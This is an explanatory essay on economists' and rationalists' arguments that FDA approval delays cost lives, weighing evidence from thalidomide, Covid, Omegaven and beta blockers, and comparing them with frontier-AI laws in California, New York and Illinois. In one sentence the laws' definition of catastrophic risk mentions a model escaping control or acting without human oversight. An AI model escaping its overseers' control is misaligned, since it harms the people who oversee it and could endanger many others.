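# Rationalist critiques of the FDA and proposals to license AI models like drugs

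## What does a drug agency do, and what would it mean to license an AI model?

A company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Economists have argued for decades that this requirement causes more deaths by delaying drugs than it prevents by keeping out bad ones, and writers in an online community called the rationalists took up the argument. Many rationalists also fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill enormous numbers of people. Some of them, and others close to them, now support requiring official permission to release the most capable AI models or, in stricter versions, even to build them.

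Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation for what the FDA does. A regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. This definition excludes the many laws that require tests or disclosure without giving anyone a veto, and the many permits that restrict entry to a market without requiring an experiment. Drug companies run their trials the way the agency wants because it can refuse the drug at the end. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from those trials rather than from the agency's decision.

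### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company, which the FDA calls a "sponsor", first tests its new compound for toxicity in several species of animal. It then files an Investigational New Drug application, which describes the drug's composition and manufacture and sets out a plan for testing it on people. The FDA has 30 days to review this application, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a training text from the University of Florida. The FDA's chart *Drug Approval Process* says that reviewers at this stage check that the trials do not expose volunteers to unreasonable risk and that the volunteers give informed consent. The company needs separate permission to sell the drug.

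The human trials have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 80 healthy volunteers, mainly to learn its most frequent side effects and how the body breaks it down and excretes it. In Phase 2, they test whether the drug helps with the disease, typically in hundreds of patients. They usually compare patients who take it with similar patients who take a placebo or a different drug. The company and the FDA then meet to discuss how to run the large Phase 3 trials, which enroll thousands of patients, test different doses and populations, and combine the drug with other medicines.

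If the results look good, the company submits a New Drug Application containing all the animal and human data, along with details of how it makes the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit to review. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists then reviews the evidence. The agency also checks the wording of the label and inspects the factory. It then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter saying it won't approve the application in its present form.

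The FDA has several ways to speed up approval. Under the Fast Track program, a company with a drug for a serious disease can submit its application in portions as the data arrive. Accelerated Approval lets the agency rely on a "surrogate endpoint", such as a blood test or an X-ray, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992, companies have also paid fees toward the cost of review, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines.

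The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approving it, because even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is roughly a three in four chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will include no cases. The company must keep sending the FDA safety updates, and doctors and patients can voluntarily report bad reactions through MedWatch. When a serious new risk turns up, the agency usually adds a warning to the label. Sometimes it restricts the drug's use, and in rare cases the drug comes off the market.

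### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Congress built this system in two main steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

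The second disaster, which happened mostly abroad, involved the sedative thalidomide. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago*, an account from inside the FDA, that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when the American application reached Frances Oldham Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, as one of her first assignments. The company repeatedly sent what it considered proof of safety, and Kelsey kept answering that the evidence was not scientifically reliable. About a year later, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The agency has put the number of affected children at more than 10,000, in 46 countries.

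The United States escaped most of this, but by 1962 about 20,000 American patients had taken thalidomide in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial. Public alarm revived a drug bill already before Congress. Congress passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, 1962, as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

The new law kept the requirement to prove that a drug was safe and added a requirement for "substantial evidence" that it worked for the condition on its label. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval, so a company had to wait for the agency to approve its drug. The law also tightened control over experimental drugs, in direct response to what had happened to the 20,000 patients. Finally, it required the FDA to review whether the drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone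 actually worked.

Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey blocked it with powers the FDA already had under the 1938 law. The main requirement Congress then added was proof of effectiveness, which had not been the problem. In its own history, the FDA defends this requirement by arguing that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. That is reasonable up to a point, since a useless drug can keep a sick person from taking a useful one. But proving that a drug works takes larger and longer trials than showing that it is not poisonous, and the critics' case against the FDA is largely about that extra time.

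### Two ways to be wrong

A drug regulator can make two kinds of mistakes. Wrongful approval lets a harmful drug through, and wrongful delay holds back a beneficial one, temporarily or permanently. Unless the tests themselves improve, reducing one risk increases the other. Requiring another trial, for example, makes reviewers more likely to catch a dangerous drug, but it also makes patients wait longer for a good one.

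The victims of approving a harmful drug are easier to see than the victims of delaying a useful one. If Kelsey had approved thalidomide, thousands of American families would have known what had happened to their children and which agency had allowed it. Suppose instead that the FDA requires another two-year trial of a heart drug expected to prevent 5,000 deaths a year. If the drug works as well as hoped, 10,000 people die whom it would have saved, and their families blame heart disease. Critics of the agency use the term "invisible graveyard" for people who die because a useful treatment came late or was never developed, and whose deaths nobody blames on the regulator.

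The size of this graveyard is hard to know because nobody can list the people in it, so any figure is an estimate of what would have happened under different rules. The figure of 10,000 for the heart drug, for example, assumes that the drug works, which is what the extra trial was meant to find out. A fair count also has to set against that figure all the drugs that looked equally promising and then failed.

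### The rationalists

The rationalists are a loose community that grew up around two websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded LessWrong in 2009 for discussion of how to reason well, especially about probability and the errors in human judgment that psychologists have documented. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has continued it since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. The community has no membership list or official positions, and its members disagree publicly and at length. But it has been interested in both medicine and the danger of AI from early on, so the same readers encountered complaints that the FDA was too slow and warnings that AI was moving too fast. Alexander writes about drugs as someone who prescribes them, and readers who like to judge policies by the lives they save and lose find the FDA an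 obvious target for criticism. Yudkowsky was arguing before he founded LessWrong that a machine much more intelligent than people might wipe them out, and the worry spread through the community long before most politicians had heard of it.

### What it would mean to license a model

Proposals to license AI usually cover only frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers generally use the amount of computation that goes into training. California's law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days at full speed to reach it. A company can therefore know before it starts training whether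 the law will apply. But computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the California law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year.

A licensing regime for AI would apply approval regulation to AI models. A developer would have to run tests that the government requires, and an official body would have to judge the results before the developer could go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell found proposals to require approval for releasing a model, training one, or running a large data center.

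Licensing is easy to confuse with other ways of regulating AI, so it helps to compare how each would handle the same case. Suppose a company's own tests suggest that its new model could give expert help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

- Under a disclosure law, the company has to publish a summary of what it found. Officials and journalists can read it, but nobody's permission is needed for the release.
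- With voluntary testing, the company may let government experts examine the model first. They can tell the company that they are worried, and the company decides what to do about it.
- Mandatory approval puts the decision with the government, which can refuse the release until the company fixes the problem.
- An outright ban makes the test results irrelevant, because nobody may build or release a model of that sort whatever the tests show.

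As of December 2026, three US states have disclosure laws for AI models, and the federal government has a voluntary testing scheme. The United States does not require approval for frontier models or ban them.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) compares with the other two. All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring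 more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
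| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing needed in order to operate | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Government approval before release | No | No | No |

These laws center on a safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, but it can do so on the day of release, with no waiting period or official review beforehand. The laws also require the developer to follow its framework, though unlike a drug maker, it writes that standard itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the framework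 and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

One provision in New York resembles a license but only requires registration. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must list only the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and some people to contact, so a company can complete it without running any tests. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York had opened its register by mid-November 2026, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

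Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers, from 2028, to pay an outside auditor to check every year whether they have met the law's requirements for their frameworks. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial stake in the other. The auditor reviews the company's compliance over the year but does not decide whether a particular model can be released.

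On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor still signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026.

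## Why do economists and rationalists say the drug agency costs lives?

The economists' case starts with the incentives of the official who decides whether to approve a drug. Milton Friedman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1976, and his wife Rose described them in *Free to Choose* (1980), a popular defense of free markets. They argued that an official who approves another thalidomide will be on every front page, while one who turns down a drug that would have saved thousands of people will hear only from the company, which everyone expects to complain, and perhaps from a few of the chemists and doctors who worked on it. The Friedmans concluded that anyone in that job, however well-meaning, would reject or postpone good drugs to avoid even a small chance of a scandal.

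Suppose a new drug has a 95 percent chance of saving 1,000 people over the next year and a 5 percent chance of killing 1,000 instead, and another year of trials would show whether it is dangerous. On average, waiting for the trials would lead to 950 deaths and prevent 50, so an official who counted all deaths equally would approve the drug now. An official who feels the deaths from a bad approval 20 times as strongly would count those 50 deaths as 1,000, which is more than 950, and order the trials.

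The trial also costs money. A company decides whether to develop a drug by comparing what it expects to earn with what approval will cost, so each new requirement makes some drugs not worth developing. Companies tend to give up first on drugs for rare diseases and drugs without patent protection, so the FDA never receives an application to reject.

Friedman had been making this case in *Newsweek* since 1973, drawing on work by the economist Sam Peltzman. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have come to market without the 1962 amendments, and concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from not buying useless ones. Friedman wanted Congress to repeal the amendments. When some readers suggested keeping the agency and running it better, he replied in a column called "Barking Cats" that this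 was like asking for a cat that barks. He thought an agency with the power to block drugs would behave this way whoever worked there.

The economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok collected the arguments in *Is the FDA Safe and Effective?*, a website they wrote in the early 2000s for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. They distinguish drug lag, the delay between a drug reaching patients in one country and in another, from "drug loss", their term for medicines that nobody develops because approval costs too much. Tabarrok has also done a lot to spread the phrase "invisible graveyard".

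Their most interesting evidence comes from drugs already on the market. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors can legally prescribe it for others, even though the agency has never judged whether it works for them. Doctors do this routinely, relying on journals and colleagues. Klein and Tabarrok argue that if patients do reasonably well under this arrangement, proof of effectiveness matters less than the law implies. Alexander gives an example from his own practice. Doxepin is an old antidepressant that makes people sleepy. One company sells it in doses of up to 6 milligrams as a sleeping pill called Silenor, for about $250 a month. The same chemical in a 10-milligram antidepressant pill costs about $10 a month, but only Silenor is approved for sleep. Alexander prescribes the cheaper pill and reports that it works well. Still, such prescriptions are a limited test of dropping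 the effectiveness requirement, since the FDA has already approved these drugs for another use.

### How strong are the incentives?

There is good evidence that officials are blamed more for approving drugs than for failing to approve them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking its approvals were too frequent to count. One of Scott Alexander's readers brought up John Nestor, an FDA medical officer who approved no new drugs between 1968 and 1972. His superiors evidently did mind the delay, because they moved him to a job with nothing to do, but he protested and the agency later reinstated him with an apology.

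People sometimes blame the FDA for delay too, though. AIDS activists in the late 1980s made the victims of delay visible, and the FDA responded with faster routes to approval. Companies with money at stake also push hard for approval. The incentive argument therefore gives a reason to expect excess caution, but it can't establish how much there is or whether it outweighs companies' tendency to overrate their own drugs.

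Another objection is that early approval can deprive future patients of knowledge that nobody will be able to collect later. Dylan, a reader commenting on the economics website Econlib, pointed out that most drugs do not do what their developers hope. Finding out whether a drug works is much harder once it is on sale, because few patients will accept a 50 percent chance of a placebo when they can get the drug. My invented example above leaves this out because I assumed that the choice is only about one year and one drug.

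### Why nobody fixes it

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when an outsider should believe that a respected institution is getting something badly wrong. He starts with the stock market. If a share were obviously too cheap, investors would buy it until the price rose, so an amateur who thinks he has spotted a bargain is probably mistaken. But this reasoning only works if whoever notices the error is rewarded. In medicine there is often no such reward, so a fault can persist for years even though many people know about it.

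Yudkowsky gives three reasons why this happens. The people who could fix the problem may gain nothing by doing so, or may lose by it. Decision-makers may have no way to tell which of their expert advisers is right. Or the system may be broken in several places, so that no single person can improve it, even though everybody would be better off if they all changed together. The Friedmans' official is an example of the first problem. Yudkowsky adds that replacing the official, or even reforming the official's incentives, might not be enough, because funders, journals, hospitals and manufacturers also respond to their own incentives.

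This theory can explain too much, since a practice may also persist because it is right and the outsider has missed something. Yudkowsky's account can explain how a fault survives, but somebody still has to show that it is a fault. He used an example from the FDA that people later argued about at length.

### Covid and "FDA Delenda Est"

Before that argument, the pandemic had persuaded many more rationalists that the FDA was dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote long weekly summaries of the Covid news on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and began repeating the slogan "FDA Delenda Est" ("the FDA must be destroyed") in them. He adapted it from the Roman senator Cato, who supposedly ended every speech by calling for the destruction of Carthage.

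The critics' best Covid case is testing. The US government declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020. The FDA normally let hospital and university laboratories use tests they had developed themselves with little oversight, but in an emergency it required them to get permission. On February 4, the FDA authorized a test made by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Within days, state laboratories found that one component of the CDC's kit gave unreliable results.

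Alexander recounts in *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab* that other laboratories had working tests but could not get permission to use them. One requirement was to try the test on many samples of the virus, which hardly anyone in the country had yet. On February 24 the association of public health laboratories wrote to the head of the FDA with an "extraordinary and rare request" to let its members use their own tests. He replied with a warning about the harm that false results could do. On February 29 the agency let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications. According to Alexander, the United States had carried out 459 tests by March 1, and South Korea had carried out 65,000.

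Alexander also describes the case of Helen Chu, a Seattle doctor who was running a flu study. In late February her team tested its samples for the coronavirus without permission and discovered that the virus was spreading locally. Officials told the team to stop. Alexander blames the FDA, but part of the obstacle was that her research laboratory lacked the certificate it needed to give patients results, and a different federal agency runs that certification program. The CDC made the faulty kit, but the FDA's rule turned that manufacturing error into a national shortage because nobody else could legally fill the gap. Alexander thinks the delay killed thousands of people. He offers no calculation, and it would be hard to do one because South Korea also traced and isolated contacts much more thoroughly than the United States ever did.

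The delays were shorter for vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on November 9, 2020 that their vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. The FDA had asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, so Pfizer waited until November 20 to apply. Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2. The FDA held a public meeting of its advisers on December 10 and authorized the vaccine the next day, nine days after Britain. Moderna applied on November 30 and received authorization on December 18.

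The nine-day delay infuriated Mowshowitz because more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid in early December. But doses were scarce and took weeks to protect anyone, so starting nine days earlier would have prevented only a fraction of those deaths. Alexander complained in August 2021 that no Covid vaccine yet had full approval. By the time Pfizer's got it on August 23, more than 160 million Americans had already been fully vaccinated under emergency authorization.

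Two later decisions show the asymmetry in blame more clearly. On April 13, 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, among almost 7 million people who had received it, developed a rare kind of blood clot. The pause lasted ten days. On November 5, 2021 Pfizer stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its Covid pill, Paxlovid, because the results were so good. The FDA authorized the pill on December 22. Mowshowitz objected that for almost seven weeks it was illegal to give the drug to anyone outside the trial, even though it was already unethical to give a patient in the trial a placebo. The delay probably harmed few people, because Pfizer had few courses ready to ship at that point, but I know of no good answer to the principle behind his objection.

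### Alexander and the Alzheimer's drug

Alexander wrote his best-known attack on the FDA in response to people who thought it had become too lax. In June 2021, the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease (The BMJ, *Nothing is right about the approval of aducanumab*, 2021). The drug clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, but there was little sign that it helped patients' memories, and the FDA's advisory committee had recommended against approval. The drug cost about $56,000 a year.

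Alexander agreed that the drug probably didn't work. But he argued that a few useless drugs were worth accepting to keep the fast approval routes that had brought AIDS drugs to patients early and, by his rough guess, prevented 100,000 deaths. He explains the agency's behavior as the Friedmans did. The public will demand that an official be punished for a bad drug but won't notice when a good one is missing, so smart and conscientious people do what the public has in effect asked them to do.

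Aducanumab fits that explanation badly, because the FDA approved it despite the kind of risk the agency is supposed to avoid. Alexander treats the drug as an exception. A simpler reading is that Alzheimer's patients, like AIDS patients before them, had organizations that campaigned for approval, so officials could expect blame for refusing. Alexander feared that approval would force Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, to pay for the drug, but in 2022 Medicare declined to cover it outside clinical trials. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2024.

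### The fish-oil dispute

To show that the FDA's handling of Covid was typical, Alexander told a story about newborn babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. The standard American fluid got its fat from soybean oil. According to the original version of the story, which the economist Scott Sumner reproduced on Econlib, researchers worked out in the 1990s that the fluid needed fish oil, but the FDA made adding it illegal. In this account, babies died or suffered brain damage for 20 years until the agency relented in 2018. Alexander wrote that everything the FDA did was like this.

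Alexander soon had to correct his first account. The damage was to the liver, and the remedy was a separate product, Omegaven, which the German company Fresenius Kabi already sold in Europe. His second account, *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, relied on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital who did the most to get Omegaven approved.

Gura first needed Omegaven in 2002, for a patient with a soy allergy, and the FDA let her import it within 48 hours. She gave the leftovers to a colleague, Mark Puder, who was studying liver disease in mice, and the mice that got it stayed healthy. Almost nobody believed the result. Gura and Puder wrote nearly 20 grant proposals without success, and Fresenius Kabi would not pay for the research either. In 2004 they tried Omegaven on a baby named Charlie, who was dying of liver disease, and he recovered. The FDA kept granting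 permission for more patients and helped pay for a small study.

The blogger Kevin Drum drew the opposite conclusion from the same speech. In *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*, he identifies the obstacles as the funders, the journals, skeptical doctors and the manufacturer, which applied for approval only in 2012, after Gura had campaigned against it in the press. The FDA was one of the few parties that helped. It suggested that she apply for a standing permission to treat patients, and it accepted a comparison with past patients when a new randomized trial looked impossible. Drum therefore put the FDA's delay at six years. He could not see how Alexander could praise the agency's staff in one post and accuse the agency in another of doing stupid and destructive things every hour of every day.

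Alexander answered with an analogy to a fictional False Data Administration that must approve every news story, a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter discovers lead in a city's water. The censors are kind to her, tell her which newspapers might pay for the necessary studies, and eventually approve the story. She thanks them in her acceptance speech, but children have been drinking the water for ten years. Nobody at the agency did anything wrong, but the rule requiring approval is still to blame for the delay.

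This is a good answer to Drum's point about the helpful staff. It also undermines his point about the six years, since Fresenius Kabi held off seeking approval partly because it was expensive and the disease was rare. But the reporter in the analogy knows that there is lead in the water, so the comparison depends on how well anyone knew that Omegaven worked.

The evidence was encouraging but rather weak. Texas Children's reported in *Texas Children’s leads effort to get lifesaving drug approved by FDA* that nearly half of babies with this liver disease used to die or need a transplant, and that 85 percent survived long term once doctors had Omegaven. In one study described in a later review, *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, the disease reversed in 75 percent of infants who switched to fish oil and 6 percent of those who stayed on soybean oil. However,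 in most such studies, babies on soybean oil got three times as much oil as babies on fish oil, according to another review, *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates*. Some of the benefit might have come from giving less fat.

A large randomized trial with equal doses could have separated the two explanations. The Boston doctors refused to run one because they expected the babies in the control group to die. A team in Hong Kong started a blinded trial, but it ended early. The FDA finally approved Omegaven based on data from 82 babies who received it and 41 earlier patients who had received soybean oil. AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), which FDA staff wrote, explains that these studies could not establish whether Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even as good. The agency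 approved it as a source of calories because babies grew normally on it.

That approval covers only babies who already have the liver disease. Drum believed that the FDA had helped get Omegaven approved for preventing the disease, but the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2023) excludes that use for lack of evidence. Alexander had complained that doctors could get Omegaven only after a baby's liver was damaged, and later admitted that he could not find the rule. It appears in the FDA's *Omegaven Intermediate Size Patient Population IND Packet* (2018), the instructions for doctors who wanted to import the drug. They had to show that the baby had two abnormal blood tests and that standard treatments had failed.

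Still, access was wider than Alexander first claimed. Hospitals in Houston and Los Angeles supplied patient data for the application, according to Texas Children's, and University Health's *UT Health San Antonio study contributes to FDA approval of fish oil* reports more than 50 patients in San Antonio from 2011. Alexander eventually conceded that he had got much of the story wrong, and he cut his estimate of the delay from 20 years to between five and ten. He did not withdraw his claim that hundreds or thousands of babies died preventable deaths. He does not say how many sick babies were in hospitals that never obtained Omegaven or how many of them it would have saved, and he would need both numbers to support the claim.

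A smaller complaint is probably correct. For several years, doctors who had good reason to think a treatment would help dying babies could use it only by filing research paperwork and importing it from Germany, and some hospitals presumably never tried. The story also fits Yudkowsky's theory better than it fits Alexander's first telling. The manufacturer saw little profit in a cheap drug for a rare disease, the funders wanted evidence that could not be gathered without funding, and the doctors with the best evidence thought it would be wrong to run a proper trial. Without Gura's campaign, Fresenius Kabi might never have applied to the FDA at all.

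## How strong is the evidence that approval delays cost more lives than they save?

Most of the famous numbers come from the 1960s and 1970s, when the FDA was at its slowest. There is good evidence that Americans in those years waited longer for useful drugs than Europeans did, but the estimates of how many died waiting are much weaker. The better studies of recent decades mostly concern the FDA's review times, which are now a small part of the time it takes to bring a drug to market.

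### New drugs before and after 1962

Peltzman, whose work Friedman relied on, estimated the effect of the 1962 amendments by projecting earlier trends forward. He concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, according to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021).

The drop in new drugs would be good if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman checked whether the drugs that still arrived were any better. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated as ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. If doctors had previously been trying ineffective drugs and giving them up, new drugs should have kept their sales better under the law, but they didn't. He concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their medicines.

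The timing is a problem for this argument. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, a paper hostile to the FDA, points out that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and also occurred in other countries. Companies may have become more careful after thalidomide. On the other hand, Peltzman found that American introductions fell 54 percent relative to British ones, and the economist Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation cut new drugs by 60 percent. The law probably did deprive Americans of many drugs. But Peltzman measured their value by what people spent, and people have spent heavily on worthless medicines, so his figures can't be converted into a number of deaths.

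### The comparison with Britain

In the 1960s, British medicine was similar to American medicine, but Britain's regulator left most questions of effectiveness to doctors. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs each country introduced between 1962 and 1971. Of the drugs available in only one of the two countries, nearly four times as many were in Britain as in the United States. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug.

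Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, also found that new drugs had injured more people in Britain, but that they had done little harm compared with older drugs. He concluded that Britain had fared better overall, but this was a clinical judgment. A count of drugs also gives a near-copy of an existing pill the same weight as a breakthrough.

His best-known death toll has changed in the retelling. Econlib cites him for the claim that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they could not get nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill that Britain had approved. In Wardell's own calculation, 3,700 was the total number of accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills over five years. He thought a safer pill would have prevented about a third of them, or roughly 1,200, and he got that fraction from nitrazepam's share of the market in New Zealand. (He also believed that the official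 count missed many poisonings.)

*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was still getting new drugs an average of 1.9 years before the United States, and heart drugs 3.2 years before. The lag has since reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that, of 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe in the previous decade, 64 percent had reached the United States first. Wardell's numbers therefore offer little support for criticism of today's FDA.

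### The beta-blocker deaths

The most often repeated death toll concerns beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. In April 1981 Norwegian researchers published a trial of one of them, timolol, in 1,884 people who had survived a heart attack. Ninety-eight of the patients who took timolol died, compared with 152 of those who took a placebo. The FDA approved timolol for this use in November and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year.

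Critics multiply the lives a drug would save per year by the years of delay. Gieringer does this for beta blockers with two starting dates. The FDA acted seven months after the Norwegian trial came out, which gives about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But there had been some evidence for the drugs since 1974, and a seven-year delay gives 45,000 to 70,000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* starts from a higher figure of 17,000 lives a year and reaches "as many as 100,000".

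The approval dates cast doubt on the larger totals. The FDA's database shows that it approved propranolol, the first American beta blocker, in 1967, metoprolol in 1978 and nadolol in 1979. Doctors could legally have prescribed any of these to heart attack survivors. Gieringer concedes this about propranolol in a footnote, and answers that doctors are reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. But a large American trial showed in late 1981 that propranolol saved lives after heart attacks too. So for most of the seven years, doctors could prescribe an effective drug but lacked convincing proof that it worked.

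The 1974 evidence came from a Swedish trial of about 230 patients. The following year, a much larger trial of a different beta blocker, practolol, showed promising results. Wardell estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. But it also damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and Gieringer's own table of drug disasters lists about 1,000 British injury claims against it.

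The calculation also assumes that every patient who could benefit would have got the drug as soon as the FDA allowed it. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that only 21 percent of eligible elderly heart attack survivors in New Jersey were getting a beta blocker between 1987 and 1992. Even the figure of 4,000 to 5,800 is therefore probably too high.

The FDA still deserves some blame. It held up other beta blockers because it suspected they caused tumors in mice, which also slowed the research that could have settled the question. John Nestor, the medical officer who had approved nothing for four years, was among the staff involved. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* notes that from 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new blood pressure drugs of the kind appearing in Britain, and that new managers then cleared the backlog. The change under new managers counts against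 Friedman's view that the agency would behave the same way whoever worked there.

### A count of both sides

Gieringer also made one of the few attempts to compare all the lives lost to delay with all the lives saved by caution. He asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs, and estimated that the drugs prevented 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period. In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 200,000 deaths a year. If all those drugs had come a year later, the country would have lost one year of that benefit, which averages out to between 37,000 and 76,000 additional deaths a decade over the 27 years.

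To estimate the harm that delays prevent, Gieringer listed the world's worst drug accidents since 1950. Thalidomide could have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 American babies. A concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children abroad might have killed 8,000 people in the United States. A diarrhea drug called clioquinol crippled or blinded thousands in Japan. All three disasters date from the 1960s, so by this count a year's delay does more harm than it prevents. Gieringer adds that the FDA avoided the last two largely by luck, because ordinary trials would not have revealed either danger.

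The count has serious gaps. Gieringer calls his estimates of the benefits "best guess" figures, and the FDA approved most of the drugs behind them before 1962, when its reviews were still fairly quick. The list of accidents also leaves out the harm that trials prevent. Tests that companies ran to sell in America gave foreign patients some protection, and nobody knows how many more bad drugs would have reached the market if no large country had required those tests. The people who would have been harmed by drugs that companies abandoned after failed trials are as hypothetical and as hard to count as the people in the invisible graveyard.

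### Faster reviews after 1992

The fees that drug companies began paying the FDA in 1992 provided a better test, because they let the agency hire more reviewers and work faster without formally lowering its standards. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales to estimate that patients and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion from getting drugs sooner, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted every drug that was submitted under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe, attributed all of these drugs' harm to the faster reviews, and ignored any good the drugs had done. Even with these assumptions, the estimated loss was only about 56,000 years of life.

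Philipson and colleagues' supposed worst case was much too low because they relied on drug injuries reported to the FDA, and most injuries are never reported. For the arthritis drug Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, those reports included 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues instead studied the medical records of patients in a large California health plan. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationally. About 44 percent of such cases are fatal, which implies at least 38,000 deaths. If each death took away 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 years of life.

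The claim that patients gained even on the most pessimistic assumptions is therefore wrong. But this doesn't show that the faster reviews did harm, because the FDA might well have approved Vioxx after a slower review too. The main evidence against the drug came from trials with results in 2000 and 2004, after it went on sale. Reviewing the original application for a few more months would probably not have uncovered the danger, though longer trials might have.

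### The rush before a deadline

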